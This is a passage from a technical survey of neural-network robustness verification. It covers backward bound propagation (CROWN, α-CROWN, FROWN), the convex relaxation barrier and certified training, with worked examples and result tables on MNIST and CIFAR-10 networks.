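Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable h from a system of linear inequalities by requiring each lower bound on h to be at most each upper bound. A suitable h exists exactly when all these inequalities hold, so the elimination doesn't change which values of the other variables are feasible.

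Suppose h is the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer, with lower line L(z) and upper line U(z), and suppose t ≥ ah + r, where a is positive and r contains the other terms. This puts an upper bound of (t − r)/a on h. Pairing L(z) with the two upper bounds gives

t ≥ aL(z) + r  and  L(z) ≤ U(z).

The first inequality is the step that backward substitution takes, and the second always holds between l and u. If a is negative, the same procedure gives t ≥ aU(z) + r. After the whole layer has been eliminated, one inequality in t remains, along with the limits l ≤ z ≤ u, which now restrict the previous layer's outputs. Under self-consistency, the remaining constraints already imply these limits, so the algorithm can discard them and move back a layer. At the input, only t ≥ a·x + d with x in X remains.

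Fourier–Motzkin elimination is generally slow because eliminating a variable with p lower bounds and q upper bounds produces pq new inequalities. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that verification avoids this growth when each ReLU has only one lower and one upper bound. Keeping both lower sides of the triangle could double the number of inequalities in t for every unstable neuron with a positive coefficient, so n such neurons could produce 2ⁿ inequalities. The survey gives scalability as one reason several propagation tools leave out the second lower line.

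### A two-layer network where the two methods disagree

Subtract ½ from the running example and apply another ReLU:

y = ReLU(max(x₁, x₂) − ½).

The true maximum of y on the unit square is 0.5. Let h be the output of the first ReLU, whose input is x₁ − x₂, and let z₂ = x₂ + h − ½ be the input of the second.

With self-consistent limits, the first chord gives z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂), so u = 1. The lower limit is −½. The second chord is then y ≤ ⅔(z₂ + ½), and substituting back to the input gives

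y ≤ ⅓(x₁ + x₂ + 1),

which reaches 1 at (1, 1). A solver cannot improve on this. The point with h = ½, z₂ = 1 and y = 1 satisfies every constraint.

Now suppose some slower method supplies the exact limits of z₂, which are −½ and ½. The second chord becomes y ≤ ½(z₂ + ½). The recursion substitutes the same expression for z₂ as before and gets

y ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂ + 1),

whose maximum is 0.75. The linear program also knows that z₂ ≤ ½, and putting this into the chord gives y ≤ 0.5.

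| Limits on z₂ | Backward bound | Two-line program | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1 (self-consistent) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (exact) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.6, the solver can prove it with the exact limits and the recursion cannot.

The construction from the first proof fails here. It sets x = (1, 1), h = ½, z₂ = 1 and y = 0.75, but this z₂ is twice its upper limit. At that point CROWN's lower line, which has slope 1, is also above the chord, so the constraints y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0.75 can't both hold.

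Elimination recovers the missing information. For a maximum, removing y leaves t ≤ ½(x₂ + h). There are two upper bounds on h, one from the first chord and one from the limit on z₂:

h ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1)  and  h ≤ 1 − x₂.

The first gives t ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and the second gives t ≤ ½. Backward substitution derives only the first bound.

A variant of the recursion that also tried the numerical limits at each layer on the way back would find the second inequality in this case. But at each layer it would have to either use all the limits or substitute every term. Suppose the quantity to maximise is y − ⅛(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ carried forward unchanged. Full substitution gives ½. Inserting the limits at the second layer also gives ½, since y is at most ½ and the other term at most 0. The linear program reaches ⅜, the true maximum, by splitting the coefficient on z₂. It uses the limit for half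 of it and substitutes the other half back to the input:

y ≤ ¼ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₂ ≤ ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛(x₁ + x₂).

The last term cancels. In the dual, this puts a weight of ¼ on the limit z₂ ≤ ½, which plain backward substitution always gives a weight of zero.

### Verifiers that give up self-consistency

Practical verifiers often give it up because better limits can tighten the recursion's own bound, as in the example above, where the bound fell from 1 to 0.75. The result is still sound because the lines remain valid on every input the real network can receive, but it may no longer be the optimum of the linear program.

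Even interval arithmetic can break the condition. Suppose a network applies a ReLU twice to an input x between −1 and 3. CROWN's lower line for the first ReLU's output y is y ≥ x, so a backward pass gives the second ReLU's input a lower limit of −1. Interval arithmetic gives 0, because a ReLU's output is never negative. With this better limit, the second ReLU is stable. The recursion still substitutes y ≥ x and returns −1 as the lower bound on the output, while the linear program uses the limit and returns 0. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the implementation of DeepPoly takes the better of the two results at every neuron. Its bound matches the linear program's in this example, since interval arithmetic also gives 0 at the output, but the combined limits are not self-consistent in general.

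Tuning the slopes has a similar effect. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how α-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, optimises separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, because the best slope for one may not be best for the other. A neuron's l, its u and the final bound can then come from three different lower lines. Branching goes further, because a branch that assumes a neuron's input is non-negative sets l = 0 regardless of the bound computed from the lines.

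### Which linear program becomes unnecessary

*Fastened CROWN* concludes that the computationally intensive method based on linear programming is unnecessary. This is right for the two-line program but does not follow for the triangle program, which verifiers with a solver usually run.

A single ReLU shows that the two-line program can give a looser bound than the triangle program. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and minimise ReLU(x) − ½x, which equals ½|x| and has a minimum of 0. CROWN's lower line has slope 1, so the recursion replaces the objective with x − ½x = ½x and gives a bound of −½. The two-line program gives the same bound. The triangle program requires the ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least x, and its optimum is 0. A lower line of slope ½ would also have given 0, without a solver. Improving the recursion's bound therefore means choosing better lines, and the same paper introduces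 FROWN, a method for tuning them.

The theorem also helps explain why Weng and colleagues certified larger radii than Fast-Lin's when they solved triangle programs exactly at every neuron. Solving the two-line programs for Fast-Lin's own lines exactly would have left the radii unchanged, so the entire difference comes from having both lower sides of the triangle. Zhu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 34 to 1,523 times for the triangle program compared with Fast-Lin, though it adds only one line per neuron.

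### The exact optimum is a separate matter

None of the three proofs involves the network's real output. In the first row of the table, the recursion and the solver both give 1, while the true maximum is 0.5. Multiplying the output by 100 changes these values to 100 and 50. A match between a backward bound and a linear program is therefore no evidence that either is close to the exact optimum. A claim that a backward bound is exact for the original problem, such as one made in 2021 for inputs in the probability simplex (non-negative vectors whose entries sum to at most one), needs a separate argument. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) still described the gap between such bounds and the true minimum as poorly understood.

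Zhu and colleagues use the constructed point x* to check individual cases by feeding it into the real network. The exact optimum lies between the resulting value of g and the backward bound, so the bound's error is at most the difference between them. In the two-layer example with self-consistent limits, the real network outputs 0.5 at (1, 1) and the upper bound is 1, so the true maximum is between 0.5 and 1.

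If the difference is zero, the bound is exact for the original problem. Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which is that every unstable neuron on the upper line receives exactly l or u, and every one on the lower line receives 0. These are the places where Fast-Lin's lines touch the ReLU. (CROWN's lower line coincides with the ReLU on a whole side of zero, so for CROWN the condition is stricter than necessary.)

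The network for x₂ − |x₁| meets the condition despite its two unstable neurons. The worst input is x* = (0.3, 0.22), where the first ReLU receives its upper limit of 0.3 and the second its lower limit of −0.3. The network's true output there is 0.22 − 0.3 = −0.08, which equals the backward bound. In the two-layer example, by contrast, the point (1, 1) gives the first ReLU an input of 0, where the chord is furthest from the ReLU's true output.

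Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to come closer to the condition by penalising both the difference in output and the distance of each unstable neuron's input from the nearest point of contact. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, this lowered the guaranteed upper bound on the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%. The error rate under a PGD attack fell only from 2.4% to 2.2%, so most of the gain came from a narrower gap between the bound and the attack.

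## 2019: The gap between the best layer-wise relaxation and the exact optimum

Choosing better lines or solving the triangle program can raise a backward bound no higher than the relaxed optimum. Whether this is worth doing depends on how far the relaxed optimum lies below the exact one. Salman and colleagues measured that gap in 2019, after proving that two approaches that seemed to avoid the triangle program's limit give the same optimum.

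### The best relaxation of one layer at a time

Their framework covers every relaxation that replaces the equation y = σ(z), for an activation function σ, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on y. These need to hold only for z between the neuron's intermediate bounds. The *optimal layer-wise relaxation* uses the highest such convex function and the lowest such concave function, which together enclose the smallest convex region containing σ's graph on that interval. This region is the triangle for an unstable ReLU and has four straight sides for a step function. For tanh, its boundary consists of parts of the curve and straight segments.

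Treating each neuron separately loses no tightness within a layer if no two outputs share an input, a condition Salman and colleagues call "non-interactive". Ordinary activation functions meet this condition because each output depends only on its own input. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, meets it when the windows don't overlap.

The relaxation is optimal for each layer separately, but it can be loose for the network as a whole. In the running example, the ReLU outputs 0 at the input (1, 1). That input is a corner of the square, so it isn't an average of other allowed inputs, and the smallest convex region containing the network's input-output pairs allows only the output 0 there. The triangle also allows ½, because it bounds the output using only the ReLU's input value, not the point in the square that produced it.

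The framework covers Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, Wong and Kolter's method and interval arithmetic. It does not cover complete verifiers, or relaxations that treat several neurons jointly or combine a ReLU with the weights feeding it.

### Two duals, one barrier

Theorem 4.1 is the duality result behind the 2019 proofs above. It requires the bounding functions to have limited slope (a finite Lipschitz constant), which ensures that loosening the constraints lowers the optimum at most proportionally.

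This is enough to guarantee a dual solution whose value equals the relaxed optimum p. Plotting each possible loosening against the values of g that it makes reachable gives a convex set, whose lowest point at zero loosening is p. The proportional limit keeps this set above a downward-opening cone with its tip at p. The region under the cone is also convex, so a plane fits between the two. The plane can't be vertical, because the cone extends under every direction of loosening, so its slopes are the multipliers of this solution.

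This argument also covers cases that arise in branching, where the textbook condition can fail. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let h be the relaxed output of ReLU(x), and suppose a branch assumes that the next neuron's input, h − 1, is non-negative. Since h cannot exceed 1, the branch leaves only the point x = h = 1, a corner of the triangle. No point satisfies all the inequalities strictly, so the condition fails, but the two optima still agree.

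In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed taking the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, instead of relaxing the problem first. Every value of this dual is a lower bound on the exact optimum. Theorem 4.2 shows that, for non-interactive layers, its best value equals that of the optimal layer-wise relaxation's dual, even though its definition doesn't use the triangle relaxation.

The reason is that a dual removes each equation and charges a price for violating it. Once the equations are gone, every neuron can choose its own z between l and u to minimise

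μz − λσ(z),

where μ and λ are prices. This expression is linear in the pair (z, σ(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. The dual therefore gets the same value from the ReLU's graph as from the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove the general case with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result about convex functions.

The running example can be worked by hand. To bound x₂ + h from above, where h = ReLU(z) and z = x₁ − x₂, put a price μ on the second equation. The price on the first must be 1, since otherwise h could grow without limit. The dual value is then

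max over x of [μx₁ + (1 − μ)x₂] + max over z of [ReLU(z) − μz].

For μ between 0 and 1, the first maximum is 1, and the second is the larger of μ, reached at z = −1, and 1 − μ, reached at z = 1. The bound is lowest at μ = ½, where it is 1.5; any μ outside [0, 1] gives more than 2. The real ReLU therefore yields the same bound as its chord, although the network never outputs more than 1. At μ = ½, the two maxima are reached at different values of the neuron's input. The first is reached at the point (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ is 0, and the second at z = 1 or z = −1.

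The optimal values of the relaxed problem, its dual and the original problem's dual are therefore equal. Salman and colleagues call this shared value the *convex relaxation barrier*. Neither theorem limits how far it can fall below the exact optimum.

### Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programs

To measure the gap on actual networks, they compared three methods:

- LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's backward pass, used for the intermediate bounds and for the final bound.
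- LP-LAST keeps those intermediate bounds but solves the final triangle program exactly.
- LP-ALL also solves triangle programs for the limits of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, so its result is the barrier itself.

LP-ALL is far too slow for routine use. Salman and colleagues estimated that checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons takes about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days at ten seconds each. They spread their experiments over 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years in total.

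One experiment bounded the *robust error*, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some allowed perturbation. A PGD attack gives a lower limit on this share, and LP-ALL and LP-GREEDY give upper limits. A mixed-integer solver, which represents each unstable ReLU exactly with a 0-or-1 variable, was given an hour per problem. When it ran out of time on some images, the result was a range instead of a single figure. The rows below are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways: normally, on examples from a PGD attack, or on Wong and Kolter's relaxed bound.

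| Training | Radius | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

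For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, solving every linear program exactly (LP-ALL) lowered the certified error by about 10 points compared with LP-GREEDY. The true error is at least another 27 points lower. LP-ALL therefore closed between 18% and 26% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the true error, depending on where the true error falls in the solver's range. At radius 0.03, where that range is narrow, LP-ALL's certified error is still nearly twice the range's upper end, so the wide range at radius 0.1 does not explain why LP-ALL is loose.

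The network trained on the relaxation behaves differently. At radius 0.1 the true error is 14.45%, and LP-ALL comes within 3 points of it. At radius 0.3 LP-ALL comes within 0.4 points of the true error, while LP-GREEDY is 7 points too high, so almost all of LP-GREEDY's looseness there comes from the backward pass rather than the relaxation. Salman and colleagues give this case little weight because the network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images.

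An error rate records only whether each bound is positive, so another experiment searched for the largest radius each method could certify, on ten images per network from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified radius. For networks trained on the relaxation, the ratio was below 1.5. Untrained networks with random weights also had a large gap, so training isn't needed to create one.

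The deepest networks in this experiment had nine hidden layers of 500 neurons. After adversarial training, the average certified radius was 0.0208 with LP-GREEDY, 0.0220 with LP-LAST and 0.0285 with LP-ALL, while the attack's average radius was 0.129. Most of the improvement came from better intermediate bounds, not from solving the last program exactly. The small differences are imprecise because the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, and many of LP-LAST's averages are exactly 5% higher than LP-GREEDY's. The attack's radius is only an upper limit on the true one, so part of the remaining gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations.

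### Where the relaxation loses information

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. Two of them appeared in the earlier examples, namely the triangle relaxation of each unstable neuron and the build-up of loose intermediate bounds from layer to layer.

The remaining source is that the relaxation gives each neuron its own interval and ignores which combinations of inputs can occur together. Take

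ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each ReLU receives a value between −2 and 2, and these limits are exact. The two chords add up to x₁ + 2, so the relaxed maximum is 3, reached at (1, 0) with both ReLUs outputting 1.5. The true maximum is 2. The two ReLUs can't both receive 2, because the pairs of values they can receive fill a diamond and not the whole square. A region drawn around the two ReLUs jointly over that diamond would give 2.

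Cheng Tang shows in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that how much these errors matter depends on the weights. Tang analyzes backward bounds with parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin. A general result limits the bound's error to δ, the distance between the two final linear functions.

For one ReLU applied directly to w·x, Tang proves that the upper bound is always exact, because the chord meets the ReLU at both ends. The lower bound is not. If the neuron is unstable, the true minimum is 0, while a lower line parallel to the chord falls to −u|l|/(u − l) at z = l. Averaged over inputs x₀ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the gap is at least

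‖w‖₂ (Φ(r) − ½)(r − 1/r),  with r = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₂ is their Euclidean length and Φ is the normal distribution function. This guarantee is informative only when r is above 1. It grows with the radius, with the size of the weights and with how evenly they are spread over the inputs. For r = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = 1 it is about 0.72. But this gap belongs to Fast-Lin's lower line and not to the convex relaxation barrier: the triangle includes the constraint y ≥ 0, which gives the true minimum of 0.

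Tang's results for deeper networks assume layers of equal width d and intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic. If all weights are non-negative and there are no biases, every neuron after the first layer receives a non-negative input. Those neurons are stable, so a backward pass that stops after the first layer is exact for the part of the network it covers. A pass that continues to the input introduces an error in the first layer. If every weight equals d⁻ᵖ, each later layer multiplies that error by d¹⁻ᵖ. For d = 100, this factor is 0.1 when p = 1.5 and 10 when p = 0.5.

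The error vanishes with depth when p is above 1 and, for a large enough radius, grows without limit when p is below 1. Tang calls this a "phase transition." The network's outputs shrink or grow by the same factor, though, so the error relative to the output doesn't change.

The same construction shows that substituting through more layers can make a bound arbitrarily worse. Stopping after the first layer preserves the lower bound of zero on ReLU outputs, while continuing to the input replaces it with a line that drops below zero. Taking the better of the two resulting bounds avoids this loss.

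### Training the gap away

The rows for networks trained on the relaxation already suggested that the barrier depends partly on how a network was trained. Salman and colleagues likewise noted that if the aim is to produce networks with a low certified error, some training method might produce ones on which the relaxation is accurate. Their example was interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network on bounds from interval arithmetic. These bounds are usually very loose, yet carefully tuned IBP training had achieved some of the best certified results of the time.

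In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested how such training affects the bounds. They defined *propagation tightness* as the width of the smallest box containing the network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box that interval arithmetic produces. A value of 1 means that interval arithmetic is exact for the original network.

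In a network with two weight matrices and no ReLUs, the true width is proportional to |W₂W₁| and the interval width to |W₂||W₁|, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Suppose the hidden values are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the output is their sum, 2x₁. If each input can move by ε, the output can move by 2ε, but interval arithmetic allows 4ε because it does not account for the cancellation of x₂, so the tightness is ½.

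In such a two-layer network, interval arithmetic is exact for every box only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Under this condition, if the entries of the d × d matrix W₂W₁ are all non-zero, the signs in one row and one column determine the rest, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. Random weights are far from satisfying the condition. At initialisation, tightness falls in proportion to one over the square root of the width, to about 0.056 for 500 hidden units, and it falls exponentially with depth.

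Mao and colleagues also proved that, for networks without ReLUs and under conditions on the gradients, a small training step does not reduce tightness if it reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation. For ReLU networks, they measured tightness on a vanishingly small box around each input. On a small MNIST network, this measurement was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05 and within 2.2% at 0.1.

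They then compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT trains with a tighter relaxation and no interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a mild penalty, and SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example.

| Training method | Tightness, radius 2/255 | Certified accuracy | Tightness, radius 8/255 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
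| PGD | 0.001 | not given | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At the larger radius, IBP training made the interval bounds almost match the exact range of outputs. LP-ALL's bounds always lie between the interval bounds and the exact ones, so the barrier can hardly be a problem on such a network. This supports the caveat, but the tighter bounds came with lower accuracy. The IBP-trained network classified 42.2% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 69.3% for the PGD-trained network.

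The tightest network was not always the easiest to certify. At radius 2/255, IBP-R had a tightness of only 0.033, but its certified accuracy was 10.7 percentage points higher than IBP's. This is possible because certified accuracy comes from a stronger verifier than interval arithmetic, so the network doesn't need to satisfy the strict sign conditions. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R are published figures, not new runs. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box that SABR propagates, standard and certified accuracy both rose until tightness had fallen below 0.5.

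Training methods that used tight relaxations often certified fewer images than those that used intervals, although Salman and colleagues had also expected tighter estimates to give better results in every case. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was because tight relaxations make the loss discontinuous and highly sensitive, and therefore hard to minimise. When they smoothed the loss with Gaussian noise during training, tight relaxations beat the leading methods on the same architecture in many settings. This suggests that the problem was optimising the bounds, not their tightness.

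Interval bounds still dominate in practice. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four interval-based methods and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy that each could reach. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when standard accuracy had priority, and progress since its introduction had been marginal. At 2/255 the newer methods were clearly ahead. The absolute figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, which is common in this field but, as they show, inflates results.

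The final certificates came from α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, run with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the best trade-offs unchanged and reduced total verification time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208.

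## 2020–2021: Optimising the bounding lines

Solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation for every neuron gives the tightest bounds a layer-wise relaxation can offer, but it takes too long on large networks. A faster option is to keep the backward pass and optimise the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the search can stop at any time and still return a sound bound.

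In the earlier example of ReLU(x) − ½x, with x between −1 and 1, a lower line of slope α gives a bound of −|α − ½|, which is highest at α = ½.

In a larger network, the backward pass also gives the direction in which to move each slope. Suppose a neuron's output has a positive coefficient a, and let z* be the neuron's input at the worst-case point constructed in the 2019 proof. With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the derivative of the backward bound with respect to the slope α is a·z*. If z* is negative, a smaller slope raises the line there, which raises the bound. In the example, α = 1 puts the worst case at x = −1, so the derivative is −1 and the slope should decrease. Projected gradient ascent takes a small step in this direction for every slope at once, moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint, and repeats.

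### FROWN

Lyu and colleagues introduced a search over bounding lines in FROWN. They deliberately gave up self-consistency, so the method can use a different set of lines in all the earlier layers for each neuron whose limits it computes.

Under self-consistency, tightening a bounding line never loosens the final bound, because it only removes points from the linear program. Lyu and colleagues found that without self-consistency, tighter lines can sometimes give looser bounds. They also proved that, for fixed slopes, moving a line closer to the activation function never loosens the final bound. FROWN therefore considers only lines that touch the function. For the lower side of a ReLU, these are the lines through the origin with slopes from 0 to 1. For sigmoid and tanh, FROWN usually optimises the point where a tangent touches the curve.

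Optimising the slopes is generally not a convex problem for networks with more than two layers, because the slopes in successive layers are multiplied together. If a network applies a ReLU twice to an input between −1 and 1, and the second neuron's limits are also −1 and 1, the lower bound is −α₁α₂. This function is not concave, so gradient ascent on such bounds is not guaranteed in general to find the best slopes.

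Lyu and colleagues compared FROWN with triangle programs on MNIST networks and timed both on the same processor. The table gives average certified radii in the per-pixel norm.

| ReLU network | CROWN | FROWN | Triangle program | FROWN time | Program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
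| 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

FROWN recovered most of the triangle program's improvement, especially in the 20-layer network. With sigmoid activations, it often did better than the linear program, which used at most three lines on each side of the curve. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 ReLU networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where the per-pixel radius grew by 1% to 9%.

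### Slopes as dual variables

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to complete verification. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, treats the whole bound computation as a differentiable program and runs it on a GPU. It takes 100 gradient steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each later branch.

Its link to the triangle program comes from duality. Let an unstable neuron have input z, output y and a chord of slope s. The dual gives the three sides of the triangle non-negative multipliers: μ for y ≥ 0, γ for y ≥ z, and λ for the chord. If y has coefficient a, the multipliers must satisfy

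μ + γ − λ = a,

and the three inequalities then give

ay ≥ γz − λs(z − l).

Backward substitution uses either the lower side or the chord, never both. When a is positive, it sets λ = 0 and μ + γ = a. The coefficient passed back is then γ = αa, where

**α = γ/(μ + γ)**

is the share of the lower weight on y ≥ z, as in Wong and Kolter's dual. When a is negative, λ = |a| and the other two multipliers are zero.

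Every choice of slopes therefore gives a feasible dual solution. A feasible dual solution also corresponds to a choice of slopes if it never puts weight on both the chord and a lower line of the same neuron. If some optimal dual solution meets this condition, the best slopes attain the relaxed optimum of the triangle program.

Xu and colleagues state that optimal slopes can reach the linear program's optimum when both methods use the same intermediate bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends the method to branching, gives this equality as a corollary that holds when the variables are optimal and the intermediate bounds are fixed.

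### A missing condition

These two conditions are not enough. In the earlier two-layer example, y = ReLU(max(x₁, x₂) − ½), the backward bound was 0.75 even with exact limits of −½ and ½ on the second ReLU's input z₂, while the linear program gave 0.5. The backward pass for this upper bound uses two chords and no lower line, so α-CROWN has no slope to tune and also returns 0.75.

The triangle program reaches 0.5 by combining two sides of the same triangle. Adding twice the chord inequality, 2y ≤ z₂ + ½, to the lower-line inequality, z₂ ≤ y, gives y ≤ ½. No slope between 0 and 1 can represent this pair of multipliers, 2 on the chord and 1 on the lower line. The proof in *Beta-CROWN* uses the ratio above to convert the multipliers of an optimal dual solution into slopes, so it does not cover this case.

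Putting weight on both a lower line and the chord can help only outside the interval from l to u, where the two have crossed. The missing condition is therefore that the limits on each neuron be no tighter than those the earlier layers' triangles imply.

With that condition and a convex input region, the equality holds. For positive a, the lowest permitted y is max(0, z), which is also the largest value of αz over slopes from 0 to 1. The relaxed optimum is therefore a minimum over z of a maximum over α. The expression is linear in z and in α separately, so a standard minimax theorem allows the order to be reversed. Choosing α first leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the same argument can be repeated layer by layer back to the input.

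Limits from interval arithmetic meet the condition, and so do limits from backward passes, even if every pass used different slopes. Self-consistency, which the 2019 theorem needed, is unnecessary here. Limits from an exact solver can violate the condition, as in the example. So can assumptions made in branching, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the equality then fails.

### Moving the intermediate bounds

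Xu and colleagues also report that α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a linear program. This is possible because the linear program uses fixed intermediate bounds, while α-CROWN can improve them.

Consider

y = ReLU(½x − ReLU(x)),

with x between −1 and 1 and also carried forward unchanged. The outer ReLU receives −½|x|, so y is always 0. CROWN's lower line for the inner ReLU has slope 1, which gives the outer ReLU an upper limit of ½. Its lower limit is −½, so its chord is y ≤ ½(z₂ + ½), where z₂ is its input.

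| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.5 |
| Triangle program with CROWN's limits | 0.25 |
| Slope ½ for the limits and the final bound | 0 |

The triangle program implies z₂ ≤ 0, but it has to use a chord drawn for an upper limit of ½. A slope of ½ gives an upper limit of 0 before the chord is drawn, so the outer ReLU is stable and outputs exactly zero.

In α-CROWN, the gradient of the final bound includes the effect of each slope on the intermediate bounds. A linear-programming solver can't include this effect, because treating the intermediate bounds l and u as variables would make the constraints nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the first linear program gave a much tighter bound than the unoptimised backward pass, but α-CROWN's bound soon became tighter still. A new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

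Optimising the slopes does not overcome the convex relaxation barrier described by Salman and colleagues. Their LP-ALL method computes each bound by solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation, and in the example it would also find z₂ ≤ 0. By induction on the layers, no choice of slopes gives tighter bounds than LP-ALL. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than some other linear programs because those programs use looser intermediate bounds.

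The number of slopes to optimise depends on how the passes share them. In a network with five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each, one shared set has 500 slopes. Giving every lower and upper limit its own set brings the total to 200,500. Xu and colleagues share one set across all passes, while *Beta-CROWN* shares fewer slopes between passes, which gives tighter bounds.

*Beta-CROWN* compares the resulting bounds with linear programs on 200 images per network. These are the shares of images certified and the average time per image for two convolutional networks.

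| Method | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 23.5% (0.4 s) |
| Triangle program, CROWN's limits | 3.5% (22 s) | 24.0% (119 s) |
| Optimised slopes and limits | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) |
| Triangle program, optimised limits | 14.0% (40 s) | 25.0% (95 s) |
| Images that withstood a PGD attack | 76.5% | 53.0% |

The last two methods certified the same number of images on each of the seven networks in the comparison. This would be expected from the equality if gradient ascent came close to the best slopes, although equal counts do not show that the bounds were equal. On the MNIST network, better limits mattered far more than solving the final program exactly. Even so, the attack failed on more than five times as many images as the best of these methods certified.

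### Running times against linear programming

Xu and colleagues report in a poster that plain backward bounds are about 100 times faster than a linear-programming verifier. In a complete verifier, however, looser bounds lead to more branches, which can use up the time saved. They measured this on CIFAR-10 robustness problems, with a one-hour limit per problem. Their baseline, BaBSR, solves linear programs and uses the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split. The table gives average times in seconds.

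| Problems | Linear programs | Fixed slopes, in batches | Optimised slopes, one split at a time | Optimised slopes, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, backward bounds were slightly slower overall than linear programs, even when a GPU handled many branches at once. Without batching, optimising the slopes made the method two to ten times faster than the baseline. On the easy problems, the full method explored 2,589 branches on average against the baseline's 585, but it still finished 44 times faster because each branch took much less time. The averages understate the difference on the harder sets, because the baseline ran out of time on 35% to 54% of those problems.

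### Other solvers for the same relaxation

α-CROWN was one of several attempts to approach the relaxed optimum without a general-purpose solver. The dual that Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018 gives a valid bound for any choice of prices, so it can also stop early. Its best value equals the relaxed optimum, and the search for that value is a convex problem. Subgradient steps of suitably decreasing size therefore converge to it.

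Convergence can be slow because the function has kinks. In the running example, the dual's upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) was 1 + max(μ, 1 − μ) for a multiplier μ between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 1.5, at μ = ½. The slope is −1 below that point and +1 above it, so it doesn't shrink as μ approaches the minimum. Steps of 0.1 starting at 0.45 would alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 forever.

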